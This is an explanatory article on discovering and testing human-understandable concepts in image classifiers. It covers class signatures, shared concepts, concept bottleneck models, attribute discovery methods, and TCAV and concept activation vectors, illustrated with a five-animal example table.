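# Discovering the concepts that distinguish classes in image classifiers, and the problem of concepts only some classes share

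## Classes, concepts and class signatures

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, or classes. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled by class (zebra, lion, cougar), adjusting it until its answers match the labels, in the hope that it will also classify new pictures correctly. Nobody tells the program that zebras have stripes, but the labelled pictures contain that information, because those labelled "zebra" show stripes and those labelled "horse" do not. Researchers try to recover this information in a form that people can understand. The features they look for, such as stripes, a hooked beak or grass, are called concepts.

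Most concepts belong to more than one class. Zebras and tigers both have stripes, for example, so finding stripes in a picture does not prove that the animal is a zebra. Inferring something about a class from a whole set of concepts takes some care.

### From pixels to class scores

Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it, and the first layer starts from the colour values of the pixels. The numbers a layer produces for an image, or for part of one, are that layer's activations. The last layer produces one number for each class, called its logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, logits of 3 for zebra, 1 for horse, −1 each for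 tiger and lion, and −3 for cougar give probabilities of about 85% for zebra, 12% for horse and 3% for the other three combined.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) sets out the usual account of how an image classifier gets from pixels to logits, in which early layers respond to colours and textures, middle layers to body parts and fur, and the last layers to whole animals. The middle-layer concepts emerge without anyone building them in, because they help the network recognise classes, often several at once. Fur and paws are useful for recognising both cats and dogs, while horns help with cows. Räz also describes an experiment in which a network that learned to name scenes developed an airplane detector, which helped it recognise both "airfield" and "hangar".

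### Listing concepts and discovering them

Definitions of "concept" vary. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by default define a concept as a notion that a person can describe in ordinary language. It may be a part (ear), a quality (fluffy) or a property of the whole scene (sunny). Researchers find a concept inside a network by tying it to the activations of some layer, in the simplest case to a single unit and more often to a direction across many units, called a concept vector. This gives a concept score, which measures how strongly the network detects the concept in an image.

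The obvious way to get concepts is to write a list and have people label pictures with it. Two widely used datasets were made this way. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which crowd workers labelled with 312 yes/no attributes. Wah, Branson and colleagues selected the attributes with the help of an online bird identification tool, as they describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Animals with Attributes covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Lampert et al. (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, built it by matching photographs to an older table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) introduced a second version, with 37,322 pictures, in *Zero-Shot Learning*. ImageNet, a much larger general collection whose usual version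 has 1,000 classes, supplies class labels but no concept labels. Caltech, which distributes CUB, warns that some CUB photographs also occur in ImageNet, so the training data of an ImageNet network may include pictures from the CUB test set.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive. CUB, which covers only birds, has about 3.7 million yes/no attribute entries. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, cite the cost of concept labels as a reason for the growing interest in methods that do without them. A predefined list of concepts also limits what a search can find. Räz points out that if the list omits the concept a network actually uses, the search will return the best of the wrong candidates; where a person sees an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Automatic discovery avoids both problems, but the groups of activations it finds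 may make no sense to anyone, and, as Lee and colleagues note, a person still has to look at each one and name it.

### The class-concept table

Researchers can record which classes have which concepts in a class-concept table, regardless of how they obtained the concepts. The table has a row for each class, a column for each concept, and a 1 where the class has the concept.

| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Mane |
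|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cougar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A class's row is its class signature, and the signature is unique if no other class has the same row. An exclusive concept belongs to exactly one class in the dataset. A partially shared concept belongs to at least two classes but not all. Whether a concept is exclusive or partially shared depends on the dataset. If the tiger were removed, stripes would be exclusive to the zebra. A concept that all five animals have, such as a tail, would add a column of 1s and would not help distinguish them.

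Two of the five animals in the table have stripes, two have hooves and three have a mane, so every concept is partially shared and none is exclusive. The five rows still all differ, which shows that every class can have a unique signature even when no class has an exclusive concept.

The zebra is the only animal in the table that can be identified solely by the concepts it has, since no other animal has both stripes and hooves. Each of the other four needs at least one absence to distinguish it from the zebra, which has every concept in the table. A tiger, for example, has stripes but no hooves. The cougar has none of the concepts, so it can be identified only by absences. This is unreliable because a 0 can mean either that the animal lacks the concept or that the detector missed it, so a zebra in thick fog may well score 0, 0, 0 like a cougar. Images without any animal, such as a photograph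 of a sofa, will also get this score.

Shared concepts can also make a classifier treat different classes as similar. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) presents an interactive tool for browsing a classifier's concepts and includes a usage scenario in which zebra and tiger fall into one group of similar classes. The imagined user then finds that a "tiger stripe" pattern is behind many of the cases where the classifier mislabels tiger cats as tigers. The scenario illustrates the tool and does not measure how common such errors are.

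### How many concepts the classes need

With k yes/no concepts there are 2^k possible rows, so giving each of l classes a different row takes at least log₂(l) concepts, rounded up to a whole number. Five animals need at least three concepts, because two allow only four rows. The table above uses this minimum, so removing any concept would leave some animals with the same signature. The horse would match the lion without the hooves column, and the lion would match the cougar without the mane column. Without the stripes column, the zebra would match the horse and the tiger would match the cougar.

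The minimum number of concepts grows slowly with the number of classes. Fifty classes need at least 6 concepts, 200 need 8, and 1,000 need 10. Having that many doesn't guarantee that all the classes can be told apart, since even a hundred badly chosen concepts can give two classes the same signature. Small concept sets are possible only because classes share concepts. If each concept belonged to a single class, telling 200 species apart would take 199 concepts, with the last species identified by having none.

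Real sets are nonetheless much larger than the bound, as the 85 attributes for 50 animals show. One reason is that researchers can't choose the columns freely. Reaching the minimum for 200 birds would take eight visible features that cut across one another almost perfectly, and there is no reason to expect birds to have evolved such features.

Detection errors are another reason. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, treat each class's row as a codeword, like those used to send messages over a noisy line. A program runs one yes/no detector per column and assigns the image to the class whose row differs from the result in the fewest places. If every two rows differ in at least d places, the program still picks the right class after up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. In the animal table d is 1, since zebra and horse differ only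 in stripes, so missing the stripes makes the program label a zebra as a horse. Four columns are enough to distinguish the ten handwritten digits, but Dietterich and Bakiri give a 15-column code with d = 7, which corrects any three errors.

Those 15 columns were designed to keep the rows far apart and have no meaning. Meaningful columns, such as "contains a vertical line", tend to leave the rows close together, because people often add a column just to separate one pair of classes. In the six-column example, the digits 4 and 5 differ only in whether they contain a curve open to the left. Extra columns also help only when the detectors make fairly independent mistakes. Two concepts that a network detects from the same patch of feathers will probably fail together, so a long list of concepts may protect against errors less than its length suggests.

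Long lists of concepts are also harder for readers to understand. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that models that combine concept scores by weighted sums use about 50 concepts on average for each class's logit, which leaves them "hardly explainable".

### Class-level and image-level concepts

The table marks the lion class as having a mane, but a lioness has none. A detector that correctly identifies the concepts in a photograph of a lioness therefore returns 0, 0, 0, which is the cougar's row. The problem comes from treating a class-level concept, which has one value for the whole class, as an image-level concept, whose value can differ from image to image.

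*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with playing cards. If the class is "Two of Hearts", the concepts "Two" and "Hearts" hold for every picture in it. If the class is a poker hand such as three of a kind, and the concepts are the individual cards, many different sets of cards belong to the class, so no single row can describe it.

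CUB's attributes were originally labelled image by image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found these labels noisy because a single crowd worker, not a bird expert, had labelled each picture. They replaced the labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows get black wings. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which removed all exclusive concepts and cut the 312 attributes to the 112 that most later work uses. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote goes wrong where males differ from females or young birds from adults, the same problem as with lionesses, which have no mane. Some of the lost detail would be kept by a class-attribute table like the one described in *Make an Omelette with Breaking Eggs* (2021), whose entries are roughly the percentage of a class's pictures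 that show the attribute. If half the lion photographs showed males, the entry for mane would be about 0.5. This records the variation within the class, but still leaves the lioness closer to the cougar than to the lion.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the class-level and image-level labels agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as certain raises this to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. The rest involve concepts that the class-level label marks as present but the worker did not see, often because the bird's pose or a branch hid them.

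Each species has a unique class-level row, so the whole row is enough to identify the bird. But when Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the image-level labels instead, the best one named the right species for only 37.5% of the test pictures. That is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, and it isn't a strict upper limit, since the labels contain errors and a photograph shows shades that yes-or-no labels leave out. Still, the result suggests that unique rows are weak evidence of how well the same concepts identify a bird in a photograph. Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting their pictures. For an experiment with two similar sparrows, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports keeping only photographs in which every relevant body part was visible.

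### Classifying through concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first computes concept scores and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues write it as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into logits. In the animal example, f could add 1 to a class's logit for every concept score that matches the class's signature and subtract 1 for every mismatch. A picture that scores 1, 1, 1 then gets the same logits as earlier: 3 for zebra, 1 for horse, −1 for tiger and lion, and −3 for cougar. If g misses the stripes and scores them 0, the model predicts horse. A person who notices the mistake can set the stripes score to 1, which changes the prediction to zebra.

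In practice the model learns f from data. On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured an error rate of 19.9% for a bottleneck model whose two parts they trained together, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models did better when the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models about 48 to 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to sharing, because a concept that several species have appears against several backgrounds, which makes the model less likely to confuse the concept with the background.

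Unique signatures also let a model recognise the species by any means and then output the class-level concept labels it learned for that species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a model would reach 100% concept accuracy without examining the features the concepts describe, such as wings. Concept scores may then carry class information beyond what the concepts' names mean, which researchers call leakage.

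Even a good detector cannot distinguish two classes that have the same concepts in the table. Koh and colleagues also graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the data held zeros for everyone else. Most x-rays of grades 0 and 1 therefore had indistinguishable concepts, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. A method for discovering concepts has to meet two separate requirements. It must find the concept in the network and in the image, and the set of concepts it finds must identify the class.

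## Attributes found by dividing the classes into two groups

Each column of a class-concept table divides the classes into those that have a concept and those that lack it. Early methods for discovering concepts started with a division and then looked for the concept. A program divided the classes into two groups and trained a detector to tell pictures of one group from pictures of the other. A person then looked at which pictures the detector accepted and rejected, and tried to name the difference. Researchers called the result an attribute. An attribute found this way is not always a concept, because it may not match any feature that a person can recognise.

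There are 15 ways to divide five animals into two non-empty groups, and about 563 trillion ways to divide fifty. Most of these divisions don't correspond to anything a person would notice, so the results depend heavily on how the program chooses among them.

### Rows that survive detector errors

One way to choose the columns is to keep the rows far apart, as in Dietterich and Bakiri's error-correcting codes, so that the right row is still the nearest after a few detector errors. The five-animal table can't correct any errors. If the detector misses a tiger's stripes, for example, the tiger gets the cougar's row. Correcting one error requires every two rows to differ in at least three places. For five classes, that takes at least six columns, while three are enough to give each class a different row. The table below does this by adding three columns to the original three.

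| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cougar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tiger with undetected stripes now scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. This differs from the tiger's row in one place and from the cougar's in two, so the program still picks tiger. But column A requires a visible feature that tigers and horses have and zebras, lions and cougars lack, and it is hard to think of one. Column B has the same problem, since it groups the zebra with the cougar against the other three. These columns are also hard for a detector to learn, because they separate animals that look alike, such as horse and zebra, and group animals that don't.

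### Divisions that a detector can learn

Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth (2012) addressed the second problem in *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes*. Their method gives each image a string of bits, balancing how well the codes separate the classes against how well a detector can predict each bit from the image. It separates the classes as much as possible unless there is strong visual evidence against doing so. Because each image has its own code, a lioness and a male lion can get different bits. On Caltech256, which has 256 kinds of object, Rastegari and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy with 128 bits per image, although eight bits would be enough to give every class a different code.

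In *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013) kept one row per class and had a program fill in the whole table. Each entry is a graded number for how strongly an attribute goes with a class. One attribute, for example, has positive values for the mole and the Siamese cat and negative values for the killer whale and the blue whale.

The program optimises the table for three conflicting properties: the rows should be far apart, classes that look alike should have similar entries (which makes the detectors easier to learn), and the columns should not repeat one another. A supplement, *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (2013), describes two settings, λ and η, that control the balance. Raising λ keeps similar classes closer together but reduces the smallest distance between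 rows. Raising η reduces redundancy between columns.

The supplement also proves a bound on the classifier's errors. Let ρ be the smallest distance between any two rows, and let ε be the average distance between the detectors' outputs for a training image and the row of its true class. If the program always picks the nearest row, it misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε/ρ of the training images. When it misclassifies an image, the detectors' outputs are closer to the wrong row than to the right one. These two distances add up to at least ρ, since the rows are at least ρ apart, so the distance to the right row must be more than ρ/2. With m images, the distances to the right rows total mε, so at most 2mε/ρ images can be more than ρ/2 from their right rows.

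The animal tables show the trade-off between separation and learnability. Distance here is the number of differing entries. Suppose the detectors for stripes, hooves and mane together make an average of ε = 0.1 errors per picture. In the three-column table ρ is 1, so the program misclassifies at most 20% of the pictures. In the six-column table ρ is 3. If the three new detectors are as reliable as the old ones, ε is 0.2 and the bound falls to about 13%. If they make twice as many errors, ε is 0.3 and the bound is 20% again. The benefit of adding columns can therefore be lost if the new ones are hard to learn. The bound covers only the training images, and the detectors may make more errors on new pictures.

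Unnamed attributes can also help a classifier. Yu and colleagues designed attributes from 518 image classes and used 2,500 of them to recognise events in videos. Mean average precision, which measures how high a program ranks the right videos, was 0.123 with the attributes, compared with 0.075 with low-level image features.

### Divisions without a name

Some of the attributes that Yu and colleagues designed for animals were easy to name. They describe one as small land animals versus ocean animals, and another as black versus partly black or not black. They could only describe a third as "like rodent" versus "tiger and cloven hoof animals", which lists the classes on each side without giving a feature that separates them.

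They suggest changing such a column to the nearest one that has a meaning, but leave this for future work. They would form the candidates by combining concepts from a hand-made table ("black or white", "black and white") or by restricting a concept to certain classes. For column A in the animal table, one of the nearest candidates is "stripes or hooves", which differs from A only in including the zebra. With that change, zebra and horse differ in just two columns, so the table can no longer correct every error in a single column. The new column also adds little information, since it can be filled in from the columns for stripes and hooves.

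Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, had described the underlying difficulty two years earlier. Attributes that people write by hand or collect from the web may not separate the classes, and divisions found automatically may not have names. They proposed involving people during the search instead of at the end. Their program, described in *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011), looks for attributes that separate classes the current system confuses. It uses attributes that already have names to learn which kinds of division people can usually name, and gives priority to the most promising. Parikh and Grauman report more named attributes and higher accuracy than with a purely discriminative search.

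### How many discovered attributes people recognise

In *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods* (2016), Liu, Wiliem and colleagues measured how often discovered attributes mean something to people. They had five methods find 32 attributes each, and later added a sixth method in an extended study, *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (2016). Four of the six are hashing methods, which turn pictures into short strings of bits mainly to save storage and computation. The other two are PiCoDeS, which learns its attributes jointly with a classifier for the labelled classes, and the discriminative binary codes of Rastegari and colleagues.

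The participants were university staff and students from fields including history and chemical engineering. For each of eight randomly chosen attributes, they saw pictures that the detector accepted and ones it rejected, and judged whether the two sets represented a consistent visual concept. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for a dataset of everyday objects and animals (a-Pascal a-Yahoo) and one of scenes (SUN Attribute).

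| Method | Basis for dividing the pictures | Objects and animals | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Random cuts | 0% | 0% |
| Iterative quantization | Overall spread of the pictures | 20% | 22% |
| Spectral hashing | Similarity between nearby pictures | 34% | 25% |
| Discriminative binary codes | Class labels and predictability | 32% | 30% |
| Kernel-based supervised hashing | Class labels | 60% | 25% |
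| PiCoDeS | Class labels | 71% | 43% |

The zeros for random cuts suggest that participants weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. PiCoDeS did best on both datasets even though it optimises for separating the classes, so a method that aims for separation can find meaningful attributes, but not reliably. Participants rejected more than half of the PiCoDeS attributes for scenes and about two thirds of the discriminative binary codes on both datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that discriminative binary codes did worse because that method learns all the bits of a code together, while PiCoDeS learns each attribute individually.

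These percentages are probably too high, because participants only had to say that there was a consistent concept, without naming it, so two people could both answer "yes" with different features in mind. The first study collected just over 100 responses, or about 800 judgements, for 320 attributes across the two datasets, so a typical attribute got only two or three judgements. Liu and colleagues left Animals with Attributes out of the user study because they thought it required expert knowledge of animals.

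Asking people to judge attributes is slow. At two minutes per attribute, one person would need 320 minutes to judge 32 attributes from each of five methods. The main purpose of both studies was to replace the person with a program that takes about 35 seconds per dataset. The program measures how closely each discovered attribute can be reproduced from the attributes that people had labelled in the same pictures, either by matching it to one of them or by combining several.

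To turn this distance into a score, the program sets aside some human-labelled attributes as a reference. It then adds random attributes to the remaining human-labelled ones until the mixture is as far from the reference as the discovered set is. If the mixture has n human-labelled attributes and g random ones, the score is 100 × n/(n + g), so a discovered set that matches an equal mixture scores 50.

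Liu and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve relating these scores to the participants' answers and found R² values of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. A measure adapted from Parikh and Grauman's work reached 0.64 and 0.89. But each curve was fitted to only six points, one per method, and the scores are poor estimates of the percentage of attributes participants accepted. PiCoDeS scored 71.5 on scenes, where participants accepted 43% of its attributes, and discriminative binary codes scored 8.4 on objects and animals, where participants accepted 32%. The program can also score a meaningful attribute too low if the human-labelled list contains nothing like it.

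### Starting from words

Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen (2017), in *Automatic Discovery, Association Estimation and Learning of Semantic Attributes*, took their attributes from the words in Wikipedia articles about the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the attributes didn't need to be named afterwards. The articles contained about 80,500 different words, including "tail" and "metal" but also "become" and "various". A program built up the vocabulary one word at a time, favouring words that distinguish the classes and cover many topics. It avoided "become" by penalising words typical of topics with no particular theme.

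To test the selection, five annotators judged 50 words for each of 100 classes. They rated about a quarter of the pairings as junk, meaning the word expressed no clear concept. The selected vocabulary accounted for 2.6% of the junk, weighted by how often annotators called each word junk, compared with 13.6% for the best of four standard selection methods. It also accounted for 44.5% of the positive associations, such as "the horse has a tail".

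The articles also supply a first version of the class-concept table, with a positive entry wherever a word occurs in the article for a class. This table contains errors, because writers leave out obvious features like an animal's head, and a sentence saying that tigers do not live in the ocean links "tiger" to "ocean". Al-Halah and Stiefelhagen therefore trained a network to predict attributes and classes together and revise the table, with a penalty for departing from the text. With the penalty, the network kept more than 93% of the positive entries. Without it, only 13% of the positive entries in the network's table agreed with the text, so the columns' names no longer described them. Accuracy was also lower without the penalty, at 30.4% compared with 45.2%.

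The final vocabulary has 1,636 attributes for 1,360 classes. On average, 29 classes share an attribute. More than 100 share "water" or "tail", while fewer than ten share "pumpkin" or "cowboy". The network was tested separately on recognising 200 classes it had never seen, using only rows taken from their articles. The right class was among its first five guesses for about 46% of the pictures, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

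Each detector still learns from a division of the classes. "Hunt" is one of the most widely shared attributes, but a photograph of a dog standing on a lawn doesn't show hunting. So a detector trained on the classes whose articles mention hunting can learn whatever those classes have in common, perhaps the look of certain dog breeds.

More recent methods usually attach names to individual pictures, using models trained on images and text. One of these models, CLIP, scores how well a text fits a picture. In *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use CLIP to help sort unlabelled pictures into new classes when some other classes already have labels. They start with a list of concepts written by a language model, adding CUB's attributes for birds, and train a layer to match CLIP's score for each concept. They drop any concept whose scores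 the layer reproduces poorly. The program then groups the unlabelled pictures by their concept scores, given the number of new classes in advance.

To describe a new class, Uddin and colleagues average each concept's score over the pictures in the group and list the concepts with the highest and lowest averages. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the group of dogs scores high on "living thing", "four-legged mammal" and "wide mouth", and low on "ocean", "wings" and "sails". They call this list a concept signature, but it includes only some of the class's averages and need not be unique. A horse, another CIFAR-10 class, is also a four-legged mammal without wings or sails. The program can use all 131 concept scores to separate dogs from horses, but a reader who sees only the short list may not learn what distinguishes them.

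The program classified 90.9% of the pictures from new CIFAR-10 classes correctly when the known classes were also possible answers. On CUB, with 170 known species and 30 new ones, the figure was 50.3%. Uddin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to subtle differences between species that a general vocabulary may not capture. Accuracy over all 200 species, tested separately for known and new ones, rose from 64.5% with CUB's 312 attributes to 67.9% with a set of 671 concepts from which the program had not yet dropped the poorly reproduced ones.

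They did not ask people whether the descriptions made sense. They prove that sending every prediction through a concept layer limits which classifiers the program can learn, but only if there are fewer concepts than classes, and all three of their datasets have more. As they acknowledge, only the agreement with CLIP then ties the scores to the concepts' names, so the score for "wide mouth" reflects mouths only as far as CLIP's own score does.

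## Testing whether a network layer detects a concept

Searching for divisions of the classes often produces detectors that nobody can name. Another approach starts with a named concept, such as stripes. To find out whether a network detects stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and compares the network's activations on these with its activations on other pictures. This works on a network that is already trained, even one trained without concept labels.

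### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The researcher collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records one layer's activations for each. These activations make each picture a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. A program then fits a linear separator, a flat boundary that separates the concept pictures from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures. To get a new picture's concept score, the program multiplies each of its activations by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results.

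The pictures can come from outside the network's training data; in one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. Kim and colleagues also tested the separators on pictures not used to fit them. Separators for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. If a separator can't distinguish the two sets, the layer probably doesn't represent the concept, or at least not as a single direction.

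A simpler alternative is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations average (5, 2) for striped pictures and (1, 2) for random ones. The difference is the vector (4, 0), which depends only on the first unit.

### The TCAV score

A layer may contain information about stripes that the later layers ignore, so an accurate separator doesn't show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. To test this, Kim and colleagues move the activations for a zebra picture a tiny step along the concept vector and check whether the zebra logit rises. They compute this effect as the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra logit, and v is the concept vector.

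The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The size of the rise doesn't matter, so a concept that raises the logit slightly for every picture scores 1, while one that raises it strongly for only half of them scores 0.5.

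Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They keep the result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras at one layer but failed this test. With the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important of the textures tested.

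In 2017, "red" also scored high for fire engines, and "female" for aprons. Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this reliance. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

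TCAV is well suited to shared concepts because a researcher can test one vector against every class. The same stripes vector gives one score for zebras and another for tigers. But these scores can't be used directly to record which classes have stripes in a class-concept table, because a class's logit may rise with a concept that the class lacks. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) found that "striped" was important for ladybugs in GoogLeNet's later layers. They suspect this is because many ladybug photographs contain blades of grass.

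### Speed and stability

Fitting hundreds of separators is slow, because a layer in a recent network can have more than a million activations. FastCAV avoids the fitting by using the vector from the average activations of all the pictures to the average activations of the concept pictures. When there are as many concept pictures as other pictures, this vector is half the difference between the two groups' means, so it points in the same direction as that difference.

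Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with fitted separators on a range of ImageNet classifiers, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones for each vector. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at most. For the network EVA-02-L/14, it took about 6 seconds per vector instead of 302. It distinguished concept pictures from random ones with an average accuracy of 82–95%, depending on the network, compared with 81–93% for fitted separators. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

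The vectors also depend on which random pictures the researcher draws. Across 30 random sets, the fitted vectors for a concept had an average similarity of only 0.22 to 0.45 with one another, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV. Part of the difference arises because the fitting procedure itself involves chance.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many examples cuts the variance to about a tenth. The paper's experiments with images, text and tables agreed with this.

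TCAV scores often don't stabilize in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose directional derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign. If 40 of 100 zebra pictures are like this and flip together, the same tiny change can move the score by 0.4. Averaging the score over s separate runs divides its variance by s. When the supply of random pictures is fixed, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting it into many modest sets to get a stable score. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as possible.

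### What the comparison pictures contribute

A stable vector can still be wrong, because adding random pictures brings it closer to a limit that depends on the kind of pictures in the comparison set. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the difference of means has an expected value of μ₂ − μ₁, where μ₂ is the mean activation for concept pictures and μ₁ is the mean for comparison pictures. A shift in the comparison pictures' mean activation therefore affects the vector as much as an equal shift in the concept pictures' mean.

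In the two-unit example, suppose the second unit responds to fur. If the comparison pictures show less fur and average (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), the vector becomes (4, 2). A furry animal without stripes now gets a higher score for stripes than a hairless one.

Changing the method doesn't necessarily help. Schnoor and colleagues prove that FastCAV and another method, PatternCAV, give vectors with exactly the same direction when the sets are the same size. Ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear separator, approaches that direction as its penalty on large weights increases. To show a worst case, the researchers manipulated a vector for a network trained on CIFAR-10 so that the directional derivatives for chosen classes were mostly positive or mostly negative, which pushed the TCAV scores towards 1 or 0. This doesn't show how far ordinary choices of pictures shift the scores.

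Choosing the comparison pictures deliberately can also make a vector more specific. Kim and colleagues compare stripes with dots and mesh patterns to find what distinguishes stripes from other textures. The resulting vector is less likely to respond to texture in general.

### Concept signals in transformers

Many recent image models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute separate activations for each one, so each patch has its own concept score. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that most of these scores are unreliable. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the same region scored fairly high for both "animal" and "person". On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces, on average only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored higher than 98% of patches from pictures without it, even in the best layers.

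The highest scores are much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues therefore count a concept as present if at least one patch exceeds a high threshold. They tested this on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, using the image-and-text model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Their method had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging the patches and 0.69 for asking the model directly whether the concept was present. The F1 score combines missed concepts and false alarms, and is 1 for perfect detection. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of patches showing the concept exceeded the threshold. The exact threshold mattered little for concepts found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe activations with a few features at a time.

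Goldberg and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to attention, the step in which each patch adds a weighted average of all the patches' activations to its own. In a simplified version of their model, a patch with score s weights a patch with score t in proportion to e^(st). Suppose one patch scores 2, another scores 1 and the other 98 score 0. After one step, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second and the rest has grown only from 1 to 1.13. With enough steps, the top scores would become nearly equal in relative terms, but real networks have too few layers for that to happen fully.

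### When a concept coincides with a group of classes

A researcher with only class labels and a table of which concepts each class has can still choose the pictures needed to compute a concept vector. For stripes, the concept pictures would be the zebras and tigers, and the comparison pictures would be the horses, lions and cougars. But the resulting vector may encode any other difference between the two groups.

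For example, suppose a layer has one unit for each of the three concepts in the animal table and a fourth for white fur, which isn't in the table. Each class has the same number of pictures, and each picture shows all the concepts in its class's row. The white fur unit averages 0.8 for zebras and tigers and 0.2 for the other three classes.

| Unit | Zebras and tigers | Horses, lions and cougars | Difference |
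|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hooves | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mane | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| White fur | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The last column is the "stripes" vector. A white horse scores 0.6 on it and a brown horse scores 0, although neither has stripes. If the network's zebra logit rises with white fur and doesn't depend on stripes, a step along the vector still raises the logit for every picture, so the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1. Repeating the calculation 500 times with new pictures of horses, lions and cougars doesn't correct this, because each repetition has the same bias.

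Testing the separator on new pictures of the same five animals doesn't reveal the problem either, because white fur helps to separate those pictures too. In the last layers, where the activations nearly determine the class, a separator can learn "zebra or tiger" and almost always be right.

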